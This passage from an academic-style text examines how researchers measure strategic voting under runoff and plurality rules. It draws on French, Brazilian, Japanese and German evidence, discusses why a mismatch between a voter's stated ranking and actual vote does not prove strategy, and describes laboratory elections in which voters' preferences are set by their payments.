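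A positive b in survey data does not prove that voters were strategic. People tend to think that candidates they like will do well, and a rating from 0 to 10 measures liking only roughly. If voters' beliefs about a candidate's chances partly reflect enthusiasm that the rating does not capture, b will partly measure that enthusiasm rather than strategy. Blais and Degan point out more generally that every test of strategic voting also tests the researcher's assumptions about what voters want and how well they reason.

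Some surveys include no questions about parties' chances. Blais and Gschwend (2010) faced this problem when they used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, an international project that adds a common set of questions to national election surveys. They counted the voters who deserted their preferred party, removed those who did so for the most important non-strategic reason, and assumed that most of the rest were strategic. This method allows comparisons across many countries, but any other non-strategic desertions left in the count raise the estimate.

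### The search for pushover voters in France

A survey respondent counts as a pushover voter if they like the front-runner best, are confident that the front-runner will reach the runoff, and vote for a rival who could also reach it but would probably lose there. In France's 2002 election, a supporter of Jacques Chirac who voted for Jean-Marie Le Pen to keep Lionel Jospin out of the runoff would have qualified.

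Bouton and Gratton report that André Blais found strategic voting in survey data from that election, but no evidence of pushover voting. They also cite Bernard Dolez and Annie Laurent's analysis of the 2007 legislative elections as evidence against pushover voting.

These negative results are some evidence against pushover voting. In the earlier example, R's supporters could change R's opponent by switching two percent of the vote, and a survey of 1,000 people should include about 20 of these switchers. A researcher would probably find at least a few, unless the switchers were too ashamed to admit it. But in a very close race, a pushover campaign could succeed with far fewer people, and an ordinary survey would not detect it.

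The 2007 result is also less relevant to presidential elections than it may seem. In a French legislative district, any candidate whose votes equal at least 12.5 per cent of registered voters can advance along with the top two. Helping a weak rival into the second round does not necessarily keep a stronger one out, so voters have less reason to try. They would also need to know a good deal about the race in their district, where polls are often scarce.

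Blais did find "inverse strategic voting" in 2002. *The Mechanical and Psychological Effects of Electoral Systems* (Van der Straeten, Sauger and colleagues, 2010) uses his term for voters who abandon their preferred candidate to vote for a fringe candidate. The term can be confusing because it could equally describe pushover voting, in which voters also leave a strong candidate for a weaker one. However, a pushover vote is useful only if the weaker candidate can reach the runoff, and a fringe candidate by definition cannot.

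A Jospin supporter who voted for Christiane Taubira because Jospin seemed safe to reach the second round could be an inverse strategic voter in Blais's sense. If the aim was to push Jospin to the left after the election, the vote was expressive. If the voter had come to prefer Taubira, it was sincere. A survey needs a question about motives, or at least a careful ranking of the candidates, to distinguish these cases.

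Surveys can support the idea that some people used the first round to send a message, but no survey of ordinary size could show whether such votes kept Jospin out of the runoff. He finished 0.68 percentage points behind Le Pen, which corresponds to about ten people in a sample of 1,500. A few mistaken or dishonest answers could hide a group that small or create the false appearance of one.

The measured level of strategic voting in the 2007 legislative elections depends on the definition, even within the same survey. It was low under a narrow definition and much higher under a broad one that included voters responding to the wider political setting. Some of these voters left their preferred party for a candidate they already knew as a local office-holder. Others considered the presidential election held a few weeks earlier and whether they wanted the new president to have a majority in parliament.

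The difference arises partly because these voters were choosing between people as well as parties. If someone prefers the Socialist party but likes the conservative mayor better than the Socialist candidate, a vote for the mayor is sincere by the voter's ratings of the candidates. A researcher who compares the vote with the voter's preferred party will still count it as desertion. Such a vote is little evidence of whether people leave a favourite candidate who is likely to be eliminated.

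### Second choices and stated motives

In November 2016 the French right held a two-round primary to choose its presidential candidate. One week before the first round, François Fillon had about 22 per cent in a survey by the pollster Ipsos and Cevipof, a political research centre in Paris. He won 44 per cent in that round. Antoine Rolland of the University of Lyon asked in Revue Politique how much of this rise strategic voting could explain.

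Rolland used the answers of roughly 1,300 people who were certain to vote in the primary. Interviewers had asked those unsure of their choice to name a second. Even if all the unsure voters had moved to Fillon, he would have reached only 36 to 39 per cent. Rolland suggested that some firm supporters of Nicolas Sarkozy had also switched, since the survey showed Sarkozy losing a runoff to Alain Juppé by 57 per cent to 43. Sarkozy supporters who preferred Fillon to Juppé had a reason to want Fillon in the runoff instead.

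A move of 4.5 points from Sarkozy to Fillon, plus 1.1 points from Bruno Le Maire, would bring the estimate into line with the result. The move from Sarkozy would require about one in five of his firm supporters to switch, or half of those whose second choice was Fillon. These numbers are plausible, but Rolland chose them to close the gap, so they show only that strategic switching could explain the rest of Fillon's rise. Some of Sarkozy's supporters may instead have changed their minds during the last week, and nobody knew exactly who would turn out for an open primary.

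Courtin, Laslier and Lebon (2018), in *The 2017 French presidential election*, classified voters more directly, by the reasons they gave for their first-round choice. Among Emmanuel Macron's voters, 41 per cent gave a strategic reason or said that they were voting against someone. The share was 25 per cent among Jean-Luc Mélenchon's voters and 10 per cent among those of Philippe Poutou, a far-left candidate with no chance of reaching the runoff. Half of Macron's voters and 70 per cent of Mélenchon's gave expressive reasons or a mixture of expressive and strategic ones.

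Strategic voters concentrating on viable candidates would produce this pattern, but 41 per cent is not an estimate of switching. A person who liked Macron best and also wanted to stop Le Pen could give a strategic reason for a sincere vote. On the other hand, the classification counts mixed motives as expressive, which lowers the figure. The sample was also unusual, since the percentages are consistent with about 176 Macron voters and 467 Mélenchon voters, although Macron won more votes nationally.

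Courtin and colleagues also asked whether people would change their first-round vote. About 12 per cent of Macron's voters and 15 per cent of Mélenchon's said they would. Among these Mélenchon voters, only a fifth would have switched to another viable candidate, while 45 per cent would have chosen a candidate with no real chance. Some may have preferred such a candidate all along, voted for Mélenchon because he had a better chance, and regretted it when he missed the runoff. But they could also have liked Mélenchon best at the time and later wanted to send a different message.

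Claims about more recent elections mostly rest on weaker evidence. After the first round of France's 2022 presidential election, The Conversation's *Strategic Voting Sets Up Emmanuel Macron-Marine Le Pen 2nd Rd. Showdown* (2022) attributed the late gains of the two leading candidates to voters who put strategy ahead of party. Such gains can also come from voters who have changed their opinion of the candidates. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to interview the same voters repeatedly and record how they rate the candidates each time.

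*Elections and plebiscites in Ecuador from 2023 to 2025* makes a similar argument about Ecuador's 2025 election. The left-wing Citizen Revolution took 44 per cent in the first round but failed to grow in the runoff. The article attributes this partly to voters who had already moved to the party in the first round to avoid splitting the vote, leaving few others to win over. It also cites errors in the party's runoff campaign, and these could have produced the same result with little switching.

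### Who switched in Brazil

In their survey of Brazil's 2018 presidential election, Plutowski and colleagues distinguished four types of strategic voting, labeled by the candidate a voter leaves and the one the voter chooses. In a "weak-to-strong" vote, such as the move from L to M, a voter leaves a candidate with little chance for a leading one. A "strong-to-weak" vote is the reverse, and nobody has a strategic reason to cast one under plurality.

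Only weak-to-strong voting was at all common, at about the same rate as in single-round elections abroad, or a few per cent of all voters if the British and Canadian figures are representative. The rarity of strong-to-weak voting agrees with the French evidence against pushover voting. It also suggests that few Brazilians left a strong favourite to send a message through a fringe candidate, so Blais's inverse voters may have been more a feature of France in 2002 than of runoff elections in general.

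A weak-to-strong vote can still have more than one purpose. Jair Bolsonaro won 46 per cent in the first round in 2018, four points short of an outright win. A right-wing voter who left a minor candidate for Bolsonaro might have been trying to end the election early, while a left-wing voter who moved to Fernando Haddad might have been trying to get him into the runoff. Both cast weak-to-strong votes, but the first needed to know how close Bolsonaro was to half the vote, and the second how close the race for second place was.

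In Plutowski and colleagues' survey, voters' confidence in their own predictions strongly predicted strategic voting. This fits the expected-gain calculation, in which doubts about the polls are a reason to stay with L. It also helps explain why two people who rank the candidates the same way and have the same best guess about the result may vote differently.

Confident voters can still be wrong, however, as Jospin's supporters were in 2002. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who have already decided to leave L may become more confident that L would have lost. Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra (2026), in *Information and voting*, avoid this difficulty by studying Peruvians who voted after early results were public.

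Ideology was the other strong predictor in Brazil. King's College London summarises research by Damien Bol, Andrew Hunter and Gabriela Aguirre Fernández in which left-wing voters were less likely than right-wing ones to vote strategically. They linked the difference to stronger emotional attachment on the left, which makes people reluctant to abandon a favourite party that seems unlikely to win. The research was not specifically about runoff elections, so it may not explain how the French left voted in 2002 and 2022. The French left also had several well-known candidates to choose from, and voters with more appealing alternatives find it harder to coordinate, regardless of emotional attachment.

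### Comparing 51 presidential elections

Aguirre Fernández also wrote *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?*, the broadest comparison of the two rules. It uses surveys from 20 countries, covering elections from 1988 to 2021. The *International Political Science Review* published the study online in December 2025.

She finds that voters leave weak candidates at least as often under a runoff as under plurality. This is somewhat surprising on Cox's account, because a runoff leaves room for three viable candidates and so, given the same preferences, fewer voters should have a reason to switch.

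But preferences and candidates differ between the two rules. Runoff elections tend to attract more candidates, so more voters may have a favourite with no chance. The share of all voters who desert their favourite could then be the same under both rules, even if voters with a hopeless favourite were less willing to desert in runoff elections. An equal rate among only the voters with a reason to switch would be stronger evidence that people reason the same way under both rules.

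The large sample can also make the comparison of voting rules look more precise than it is. It averages about 1,450 people per election, enough to estimate a low overall rate of switching fairly well. But the voting rule applies to a whole election, and most countries keep the same rule for long periods, so the evidence for comparing rules is closer to 20 countries than to 74,063 independent voters. A few countries with unusually strong parties or unusually good polls could affect the difference between rules. It is safer to conclude that a runoff does not eliminate switching than that a runoff increases it.

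### Why the figures differ

The studies measure related but different things, as the following table shows. The British and Canadian elections used plurality and are there for comparison.

| Election | Evidence | What the researchers looked for | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five British and Canadian elections | Voter surveys | Votes for the preferred main contender by people whose favourite was not one | 3–5% of all voters; about a third of those with a reason |
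| France 2002, presidential | Voter survey | Several kinds of strategic voting | Some strategic voting, including votes for fringe candidates; no sign of pushover voting |
| France 2007, legislative | 3,825 people, interviewed before the first round | Desertion, on a narrow and a broad definition | Low on the narrow definition, much higher on the broad one |
| France 2016, primary of the right | About 1,300 likely voters, one week before | Switching needed to explain the polling gap | Up to 5.6 points, inferred |
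| France 2017, presidential | Voters' stated reasons; unrepresentative sample | Strategic reasons or votes against someone | 41% of Macron's voters, 25% of Mélenchon's |
| Brazil 2018, presidential | National voter survey | Four types of strategic voting | Weak-to-strong about as common as in single-round elections; little of the rest |
| 51 presidential elections, 1988–2021 | 74,063 people in 20 countries | Desertion of weak candidates | At least as common under a runoff as under plurality |

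Estimates of strategic voting range from 3 to 5 per cent in Britain and Canada to 41 per cent among Macron's voters, mostly because they define it differently. The British and Canadian figures are shares of all voters and count only people who voted for someone other than their favourite. The Macron figure is a share of his voters alone and includes people who preferred him but also had a strategic reason to vote for him. The two results for France's 2007 legislative elections describe the same voters, so the difference between them also comes from the definitions used.

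Definitions cannot fully explain why Plutowski and colleagues found little sign in Brazil that voters left strong candidates, whereas Rolland's explanation of the 2016 primary requires a fifth of Sarkozy's firm supporters to have done so. French primary voters may have paid more attention to polls about the runoff, and those who moved from Sarkozy to Fillon could stay with the same party. But Rolland inferred the switch from a gap between a poll and a result, while Plutowski and colleagues looked for switching among individual voters. The Brazilian evidence deserves more weight until interviews conducted both before and after the vote show that Sarkozy's supporters switched.

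## Why a mismatch between ranking and vote does not prove strategy

A survey respondent whose reported vote does not match their stated ranking may not have voted strategically, although researchers often conclude that they left their favourite to affect the result. The respondent may have voted sincerely and made a mistake in the questionnaire, or may have voted for someone other than their favourite for reasons unrelated to the state of the race.

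Non-strategic reasons for a mismatch can be common. Meffert and Gschwend (2011), in *Polls, coalition signals and strategic voting*, report an experiment they ran during two German state election campaigns. The 200 participants, all students eligible to vote in Germany, ranked five parties, read campaign news on a computer and then cast a vote. The parties and their programmes were real, but Meffert and Gschwend made up the polls. Some participants saw the small party they liked best at 7 or 10 per cent, above the 5 per cent it needed to enter parliament. Others saw it at 4 or 5 per cent, where a strategic voter would have to consider whether a vote for it might be wasted.

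Forty-eight participants, or 24 per cent, voted for a party they had not ranked first. If most of them had been responding to the race, close polls should have produced more such votes than safe ones, but the rates were 23.7 per cent with close polls and 24.6 per cent with safe ones. Only ten of the 48 mentioned polls or a party's chances when explaining their vote, and all ten had seen close polls.

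Only about 65 people saw safe polls, so the margin of error for the difference between the two rates is about 13 points, and the polls may well have changed a few votes. The 24.6 per cent rate is more telling than the difference, because these participants voted for a different party within an hour of ranking their own first, although they had little strategic reason to do so and gave none.

### Mismatches without strategy

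Respondents who rate a dozen candidates from 0 to 10 will often give two of them the same score. If L and M share the highest score, say 8, and the researcher records only L as the favourite, a sincere vote for M looks like a switch away from L. Researchers can avoid this by treating both as favourites, as Meffert and Gschwend did when they counted strategic voters.

Slips are harder to deal with because they do not cancel out. Suppose a race has thirteen candidates, three of them viable, and a supporter of a viable candidate mistakenly gives the top mark to another candidate at random. Ten times in twelve, that other candidate will not be viable, and the supporter's answers will look just like those of a voter who moved from a weak candidate to a strong one. Runoff elections tend to attract more candidates than plurality elections, so slips could account for part of the slightly higher desertion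 rate that *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* reports for runoffs.

People also change their minds between the survey and the vote. Suppose a supporter of L is interviewed ten days before the election, then watches a debate, comes to prefer M and votes for M. The vote is sincere, but the survey shows a mismatch. This probably explains many of the mismatches in the German experiment, whose participants read an average of 29 articles during the study. Old party loyalties are an even worse guide to someone's favourite on election day, and Blais and Gschwend compared votes with short-term preferences instead.

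Which candidate a voter ranks first can depend on the survey question. A voter may feel warmest towards L but think M would govern better, and vote for M without considering the polls. This voter would favour L if asked "How much do you like each candidate?" but M if asked "Who would make the best president?"

Protest votes for fringe candidates are easy to distinguish from strategic votes, because fringe candidates are not viable. Protest votes for viable candidates are harder to identify. For example, a voter whose favorite is L, a candidate who is not viable, may vote for M to punish L's party. If M is also the viable candidate this voter likes best, the ballot looks exactly like a strategic one.

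Others vote as their party or their spouse suggests. In the German experiment, some participants read that politicians from a large party and a small one hoped to govern together. Those who noticed this message were up to eight points more likely to leave the party they had ranked first, though the estimate is imprecise. Meffert and Gschwend regard such voters as passive followers unless their expectations about the result changed too. If switching means voting to affect the result, the voter's purpose should determine whether a vote counts as switching. Someone who follows L's leader to M to keep C out of the runoff has switched, even if the leader worked out the tactic, but someone who follows out of loyalty, or votes with a spouse to keep the peace, has not.

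Some people may like to back a winner. Under plurality, this is hard to distinguish from strategic voting, since both motives can make voters abandon a hopeless candidate for a leading one. In a runoff election, the two motives can produce different votes. If R is certain to qualify but has no chance of winning outright, a voter who wants to back a winner should vote for R, while a strategic supporter of L should vote for M or C, who are competing for second place.

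Some survey respondents also say they voted for the winner when they did not. Pons and Tricaud (*Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, 2017) point out that this inflates estimates of strategic voting. The risk is probably greater when the interview follows the second round. A supporter of L who voted for L in April and for M in May may report voting for M in both rounds.

### Switching that leaves no mismatch

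Surveys can also make the opposite error and miss voters who did switch. A supporter of L who votes for M may later tell an interviewer that M was the better candidate all along. Psychologists explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own opinion, which people can relieve by changing that opinion. Pons and Tricaud note that this leads surveys to underestimate strategic voting. The switch goes uncounted whether the voter has come to prefer M or only says so.

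The evidence that voting changes preferences is mixed. *Cognitive dissonance, political participation, and changes in policy preferences*, by Artiga Gonzalez, Capozza and Granic, describes an experiment designed to isolate the effect. An earlier version, *Can Cognitive Dissonance Theory Explain Action Induced Changes in Political Preferences?* (2022), reports that people who had expressed support for a losing candidate moved their own preferences closer to that candidate's. The effect depended strongly on who won.

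Elinder (2009, *Correcting Mistakes*) used the minimum voting age to separate people who could vote from people who could not, and found no effect of voting on political attitudes in Sweden or the United States. Elinder measured attitudes just before elections, so the result is mainly evidence against a lasting change. It is weaker evidence about what people tell an interviewer in the week after they vote, when many election surveys take place. Neither study shows how many voters who desert their favourite candidate later name a different favourite.

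Polls can also change voters' rankings before anyone votes. Some of the people who joined Mélenchon during the 2022 campaign may have given up on Jadot or Roussel because of the polls, then grown used to Mélenchon as their candidate. A survey that first interviewed them in April would record a sincere vote. That would be correct if they had come to like Mélenchon best, but it would miss a strategic switch if they had merely named the candidate they had decided to vote for.

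### False and hidden switchers in a survey of 1,000

Suppose 250 of 1,000 respondents have a favourite who is not viable, and 50 of them switch. A researcher counts everyone whose reported vote differs from their stated favourite as an apparent switcher. Among the other 950 people, 4 per cent show a mismatch by error, which adds 38 false switchers. If 15 of the true switchers name the candidate they voted for as their favourite, the researcher does not count them.

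| | True switchers found | False switchers | Apparent switchers | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| 4% of the others mismatch by error | 50 | 38 | 88 | 43% |
| 15 true switchers also rename their favourite | 35 | 38 | 73 | 52% |

An error rate of 4 per cent is low compared with Germany, where a quarter of participants left their party without a strategic reason. But it still wrongly counts 38 of the 950 people who don't switch as strategic voters, when only 50 people switch.

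Renaming hides 15 switchers, which lowers the total from 88 to 73, closer to the true figure of 50, but makes the list of switchers less accurate. If the error rate were 1.6 per cent instead of 4, about 15 false switchers would replace the hidden ones, and the survey would report the correct total with 15 of the wrong people in it. Two surveys can therefore agree on the amount of switching even if neither has correctly identified who switched.

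The mix of true and false switchers affects studies of who switches. Suppose 60 per cent of true switchers are confident in their predictions of the result, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. Among the 73 apparent switchers, the figure would be about 44 per cent, so the difference would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 14. Random errors would, if anything, weaken the apparent link between confidence and strategic voting, so they cannot explain the strong link that Plutowski and colleagues found in Brazil.

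A researcher can exclude some ranking errors by counting only people who ranked a non-viable candidate first but voted for a viable one. If L is not viable and M is, this excludes a supporter of L who voted for L but ranked M first by mistake, while still counting a supporter of M who voted for M but ranked L first by mistake. *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) cites evidence that survey estimates of strategic voting can differ by a factor of seven depending on the survey's design.

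### Japan: strategic voters who stay with their favourite

If strategic voters usually do best by voting for their favourite, even a perfect survey of voters' rankings and votes would miss most of them. In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimated that between 63.4 and 84.9 per cent of voters in a Japanese general election were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent cast a misaligned vote, meaning a vote for someone other than their favourite. They argue that earlier researchers, whose estimates ranged from 3 to 17 per cent, had measured misaligned votes and called them strategic voting.

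The share of strategic voters can be much larger than the share of misaligned votes because most strategic voters have no reason to abandon their favourite candidate. Suppose there are ten towns of equal size, and in each 40 per cent of voters like a liberal candidate best. In nine of them the liberal is one of the two leading candidates and gets all of those votes. The tenth town is in a conservative district where the liberal cannot win, and there the liberal gets only 16 per cent, because three-fifths of the town's liberals vote for someone else. If the same proportion of all voters is strategic, 60 per cent of voters in the ten towns are strategic, but only 2.4 per cent have cast a misaligned vote.

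Kawai and Watanabe inferred voters' preferences from official results, without interviews. *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2010), an earlier version of their paper, explains the method. They used 175 single-member plurality districts from the 2005 election, averaging about nine municipalities each. Municipalities in the same district have the same candidates, and Kawai and Watanabe assume that their voters also have the same beliefs about the race. If a party does better in the district's older municipalities, older voters probably like it more. The estimate of how much more depends on how many of the party's supporters voted for another party, so the method gives ranges instead of single figures.

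They then compared similar municipalities in different districts, like the towns in the example. If everyone voted sincerely, these municipalities should vote alike, apart from chance and differences between the candidates. Systematic differences suggest that voters responded to the race in their own district, and larger differences require more strategic voters. To find the misaligned share, Kawai and Watanabe simulated an election in which everyone voted sincerely and compared it with the real one. In the 2010 version, sincere voting would have given the opposition Democratic Party between 17 and 40 more of the 175 seats, so a few misaligned votes can change many seats.

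Kawai and Watanabe's high estimate of the share of strategic voters depends on a loose assumption about beliefs. They require only that voters consider ties between stronger candidates at least as likely as ties involving weaker ones. A strategic voter in their model may therefore think that a distant third has almost as good a chance as the runner-up, and vote for the third-placed candidate just as a sincere voter would.

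The Communist Party's results suggest that this happens often in the model. In the 2010 version, Communist candidates averaged 7.7 per cent and would have had between 8.4 and 10.2 per cent if everyone had voted sincerely. Their net loss was therefore at most a quarter of their natural supporters, although at least three-quarters of voters were supposed to be strategic. Indifference between the other parties is not a convincing explanation, because the same model places the Communists close to the Democrats and far from the governing party. If the model is right, many strategic Communists must have thought their candidate had a real chance, even though the third-placed candidate trailed the second by 28 points in the average district. It seems more likely that some of them would have voted Communist whatever the polls showed.

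The model also leaves out most of the motives that complicate survey evidence. Its sincere voters always choose their favourite, so only strategic voters can cast misaligned votes. It treats a protest vote as either a preference or chance. The Japanese figures are therefore good evidence that strategic voters can far outnumber misaligned votes, but weaker evidence that most voters are strategic.

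### Germany: two votes on one ballot paper

Spenkuch's estimates are lower. In German federal elections, each voter casts one vote for a party, called the list vote, and another for a district candidate. Parties win parliamentary seats roughly in proportion to their list votes, so most people have good reason to give that vote to the party they prefer. The district candidate with the most votes wins, so supporters of a hopeless candidate have a reason to vote for someone else. The list vote can therefore be used in place of a stated ranking, with the advantage that it is a real vote.

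Spenkuch compared precincts within the same district in the 2005 and 2009 elections. Suppose a party with a hopeless candidate gets 10 per cent of list votes in one precinct and 20 per cent in another. If its candidate's share is only 6.5 points higher in the second precinct, about 65 per cent of the party's supporters are staying with the candidate and 35 per cent are leaving. Because this estimate uses the difference between precincts, it is not affected by any personal appeal the candidate has throughout the district.

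The estimate was about 35 per cent, and it held up under more than 25 ways of deciding which candidates were hopeless. Voters who deserted those candidates tended to choose the candidate of a possible coalition partner, and desertion was much more common where voters had an acceptable alternative. The data did not fit the idea that they merely wanted to back the winner. This is better evidence of strategy than a mismatch in a survey, because careless answers and faulty memories cannot produce it.

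However, German parties sometimes ask for what Meffert and Gschwend call a "rental vote", in which a large party's supporters give their list vote to its small partner to help it pass the 5 per cent threshold. If they then vote for the large party's candidate, they look like supporters of the small party who have deserted it. Spenkuch defines a voter's preferred party as the one they want to win the next seat, which makes the rental vote sincere by definition. But the small party is still not these voters' favourite, and their votes could raise the estimate.

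The German and Japanese figures also measure different things. Spenkuch's 35 per cent is the share of people with a hopeless favourite who abandon that favourite. A voter who stays with a hopeless favourite, wrongly thinking it can win, counts as sincere in Spenkuch's analysis but could count as strategic in Kawai and Watanabe's. The German figure is close to the one-third that Blais and Degan reported from British and Canadian surveys, which is reassuring given how different the methods are.

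Spenkuch also derived a minimum of 9 per cent for strategic voting from a German by-election in which a party could gain a seat by getting fewer votes. Pons and Tricaud, citing a later version of the study, give 8 per cent. The estimate avoids the problem of not knowing which party voters prefer, because the rule gave the party's own supporters a reason to withhold their votes that voters elsewhere did not have.

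An electorate may have no fixed share of strategic voters. Spenkuch (2018), in *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, studied the same German system and found that neither the standard model of pivotal voting nor the idea that people enjoy supporting their favourite could explain the main patterns. Voters also did not divide neatly into sincere and strategic types. The same person might leave L when R is a serious threat and stay when little is at stake, so a survey could find different shares of strategic voters in two elections with an identical electorate.

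### A ranking of candidates is not a ranking of runoffs

The Japanese and German votes all took place under plurality, where a strategic voter compares candidates. In the first round of a runoff election, a strategic voter compares possible runoff pairs, and a ranking of candidates is weak evidence of how they compare those pairs.

Suppose a voter ranks four candidates in the order L, M, C, R. There are six possible runoffs, and fifteen ways to compare one with another. The ranking settles only five of these comparisons. For example, a runoff between L and M must be better for this voter than one between M and R, because the worst result of the first is the best result of the second. But the ranking cannot show whether the voter should prefer a runoff between M and R to one between C and R. When R is certain to qualify, the ranking settles none of the comparisons between the runoffs that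 remain possible.

The earlier calculation for two supporters of L shows how this affects a survey. Both voters rank the candidates in the same order, but one gives M 80 points out of 100 and the other gives M 60. The last two columns show how much each voter gains from each ballot, compared with not voting.

| Vote | Usual classification | Voter who gives M 80 | Voter who gives M 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
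| L (first choice) | Sincere | 14.75 | 23.75 |
| M (second choice) | Strategic | 671 | −238 |
| C (third choice) | Unexplained | −685.75 | 214.25 |

The voter who gives M 60 would be making a mistake by casting the vote usually classified as strategic, because the best available vote is the one that the classification leaves unexplained. The classification works for the other voter, but a researcher cannot tell the two voters apart from their rankings.

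A runoff also gives supporters of viable candidates reasons to vote for someone else. A supporter of M may vote for C because C would be the stronger opponent for R, and a supporter of R may cast a pushover vote, which is a vote for a weak candidate whom R could easily beat in the runoff. In a survey, either vote looks like a careless answer. Some of the 38 false switchers in the example might therefore have voted strategically, and a researcher who discards every mismatch among supporters of viable candidates will discard them too.

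It would be just as wrong to treat all such votes as strategic merely because a clever argument exists for them. Blais and colleagues suspect that many voters cannot follow this kind of reasoning or are not convinced by it. To tell whether a vote was strategic, a researcher has to know what the voter believed. Most surveys ask at best about each candidate's chances, which Blais and colleagues call a "far cry" from beliefs about when a single vote would be decisive. In the invented race, for example, R has the best chance of reaching the runoff, so a vote for R cannot change who gets there.

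### What better surveys can fix

Interviewing the same people before and after the first round prevents most renaming, because voters name a favourite before they have a vote to justify. In the example, it could reveal the 15 hidden switchers. But it also makes people who really changed their minds look like switchers. If 30 people come to prefer another candidate between the first interview and the vote, the survey adds 30 false switchers along with the 15 true ones. Holding the first interview in the last few days before the vote reduces the number of false switchers, although months of polls may have shaped voters' rankings by then. The second interview should come before the runoff, while respondents have only one vote to remember.

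Unlike rankings, ratings show how strongly people prefer one candidate to another, but a scale from 0 to 10 is rather coarse for the purpose. In the earlier calculation, a voter who gives R zero should want M in the runoff only if M's rating is at least 1.44 times C's. Someone who would score C at 45 out of 100 has to choose between a 4 and a 5. A 6 for M is enough if C gets 4, but even a 7 is too low if C gets 5. This rounding hardly matters for voters with a clear preference between the two runoffs, but it means the ratings cannot settle the doubtful cases.

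For a runoff election, the most useful questions to add to a survey would be about pairings, such as whether M or C would be more likely to beat R. In a crowded race, it could cover only a few of the possible runoffs. Respondents' hopes will also influence their answers. In the German experiment, participants who saw polls putting their preferred small party at 4 per cent predicted on average that it would get 6.4 per cent. Their forecasts fell when the polls were worse, so such answers are still informative. But a voter who has already decided to leave L may understate L's chances to justify the decision, and no question about beliefs can rule that out.

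Asking people for their reasons is easy and can identify protest votes and favours to a spouse, but it misses some strategic voters. Meffert and Gschwend's count of ten strategic voters is a minimum because it includes only participants who volunteered a strategic reason. Offering participants a ready-made reason did not solve this problem. Eleven agreed that their preferred party had no chance, but their agreement was unrelated to the polls they had seen or to the strategic reasons that participants gave in their own words. People can also give a strategic reason for a sincere vote.

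Survey experiments that vary the polls give the best evidence of cause. If researchers assign the polls at random, careless answers and protest votes should be about equally common in each group, so any difference in voting must come from the polls or from luck. In a runoff election, researchers could keep the first-round figures the same and change only the predicted runoff results. Half of the respondents would read that M would beat R and C would lose to R, and the other half would read the reverse. Strategic supporters of L should move towards whichever candidate could beat R, while people who like to back the first-round leader would have no reason to react.

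Such an experiment would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in misaligned votes from 24 to 29 per cent. Meffert and Gschwend had groups of about 135 and 65. The result would also be an average, so researchers could not tell from it which individuals were strategic, and movements in opposite directions could cancel out.

A poll may make people like M more, as well as making a vote for M seem more useful. Researchers can ask for the ratings again after showing the poll, but respondents who have already decided to vote for M may raise M's rating to match their decision. Every survey has to rely on what people say about whom they like best, which is why Blais and colleagues paid participants according to who won.

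## Laboratory elections in which voters' preferences are known

In laboratory elections, researchers can assign voters' preferences instead of asking about them. The candidates are letters or colours, and each participant's payment depends on who wins. Blais and colleagues placed five candidates on a line from 0 to 20, with A at 1, B at 6, C at 10, D at 14 and E at 19. A participant at position 18 would earn 19 euros if E won, 16 if D won, 12 for C, 8 for B and 3 for A. Anyone at that position who wanted to earn more would therefore prefer the candidates in that order.

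Laboratory elections in which voters' preferences are known avoid the main fault of surveys, because a participant's ranking of the candidates stays the same before and after the vote. If the participant at position 18 votes for D, for example, that vote is certainly not for their first choice.

Some participants vote carelessly even when their preferences are known. In the second round, the only sensible vote is for the candidate whose victory would pay the participant more. In the experiment by Blais and colleagues, 94 per cent of second-round votes went to that candidate, 5 per cent went to the other and 1 per cent were spoiled. Researchers also still have to make assumptions about what participants believed about the race, because they cannot learn this from the payments.

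### 734 people and five candidates

Blais and colleagues ran 23 sessions in Paris, Lille and Montreal in 2006 and 2007, with 734 participants, mostly in groups of 21 and the rest in groups of about 63. Each position from 0 to 20 had one participant, or three in the large groups, and everyone knew this. Each group voted in four plurality elections and four two-round elections, and participants got new positions for the second set. They could not talk to one another. After each election they saw every candidate's score, which served as a poll for the next one. At the end, the researchers drew one election at random and paid everybody according to its result.

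Candidate C, in the centre, was the Condorcet winner. If everyone in a group of 21 had voted sincerely, B and D would have received 4.5 votes each on average and the other three candidates 4 each, so the eliminated candidates could not be predicted from the positions alone. Within a few elections, though, votes in the two-round series were concentrated on B, C and D, and neither A nor E ever won.

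The researchers then tested four ways of predicting each first-round vote. A sincere voter picks the closest candidate. A voter who follows the strict calculation picks the ballot with the highest expected payment, knowing how the others will vote except for a small chance that one of them makes a mistake. The other two methods are rules of thumb. In one, the voter picks the closer of the two candidates with the most votes, and in the other, the closest of the top three.

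| Prediction | Testable votes, two rounds | Correct in the first two-round election | Correct in the fourth | Correct in all four | For comparison: fourth plurality election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere vote | 2,646 | 74% | 55% | 62% | 45% |
| Strict calculation | 574 | 54% | 63% | 57% | 87% |
| Best of the top two | 2,760 | 43% | 67% | 57% | 80% |
| Best of the top three | 2,646 | 64% | 76% | 71% | 67% |

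Under plurality, the strict calculation predicted votes very well once people had some practice. In two-round elections, the rule "pick the best of the top three" described votes best, which is consistent with Cox's argument that three candidates can be viable in the first round. Supporters of A and E learned to vote for someone else, usually the moderate on their own side.

The strict calculation did less badly than the table suggests. It produced a single best ballot for only about a fifth of the 2,936 first-round votes, and in 70 per cent of cases all five ballots came out equal. This was partly because a ballot could seldom change the result and partly because of the payment scheme. For the participant at position 18, a runoff that includes C is worth 12 euros, because C would win it. A runoff between B and D is also worth 12 euros on average, because it is equally likely to pay 8 or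 16. The runoffs among B, C and D are likewise worth the same as each other to everyone at position 14 or above and at position 6 or below, so voting for the nearer moderate cost these participants nothing.

The 57 per cent and the 71 per cent therefore describe different sets of votes. Participants passed over a ballot that the calculation identified as the best in only about 245 votes, 8 per cent of the total. That figure depends on what the researchers assumed about participants' beliefs. When they assumed instead that participants expected the previous result to repeat, the calculation's success rate in the last three elections fell from 59 per cent to 54 per cent.

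### The voter at position 7

The calculation and the rule of thumb differ mainly at positions 7 and 13. As in the earlier example, a participant at position 7 likes B best but should vote for C, because any runoff that includes C is worth one euro more than a runoff between B and D.

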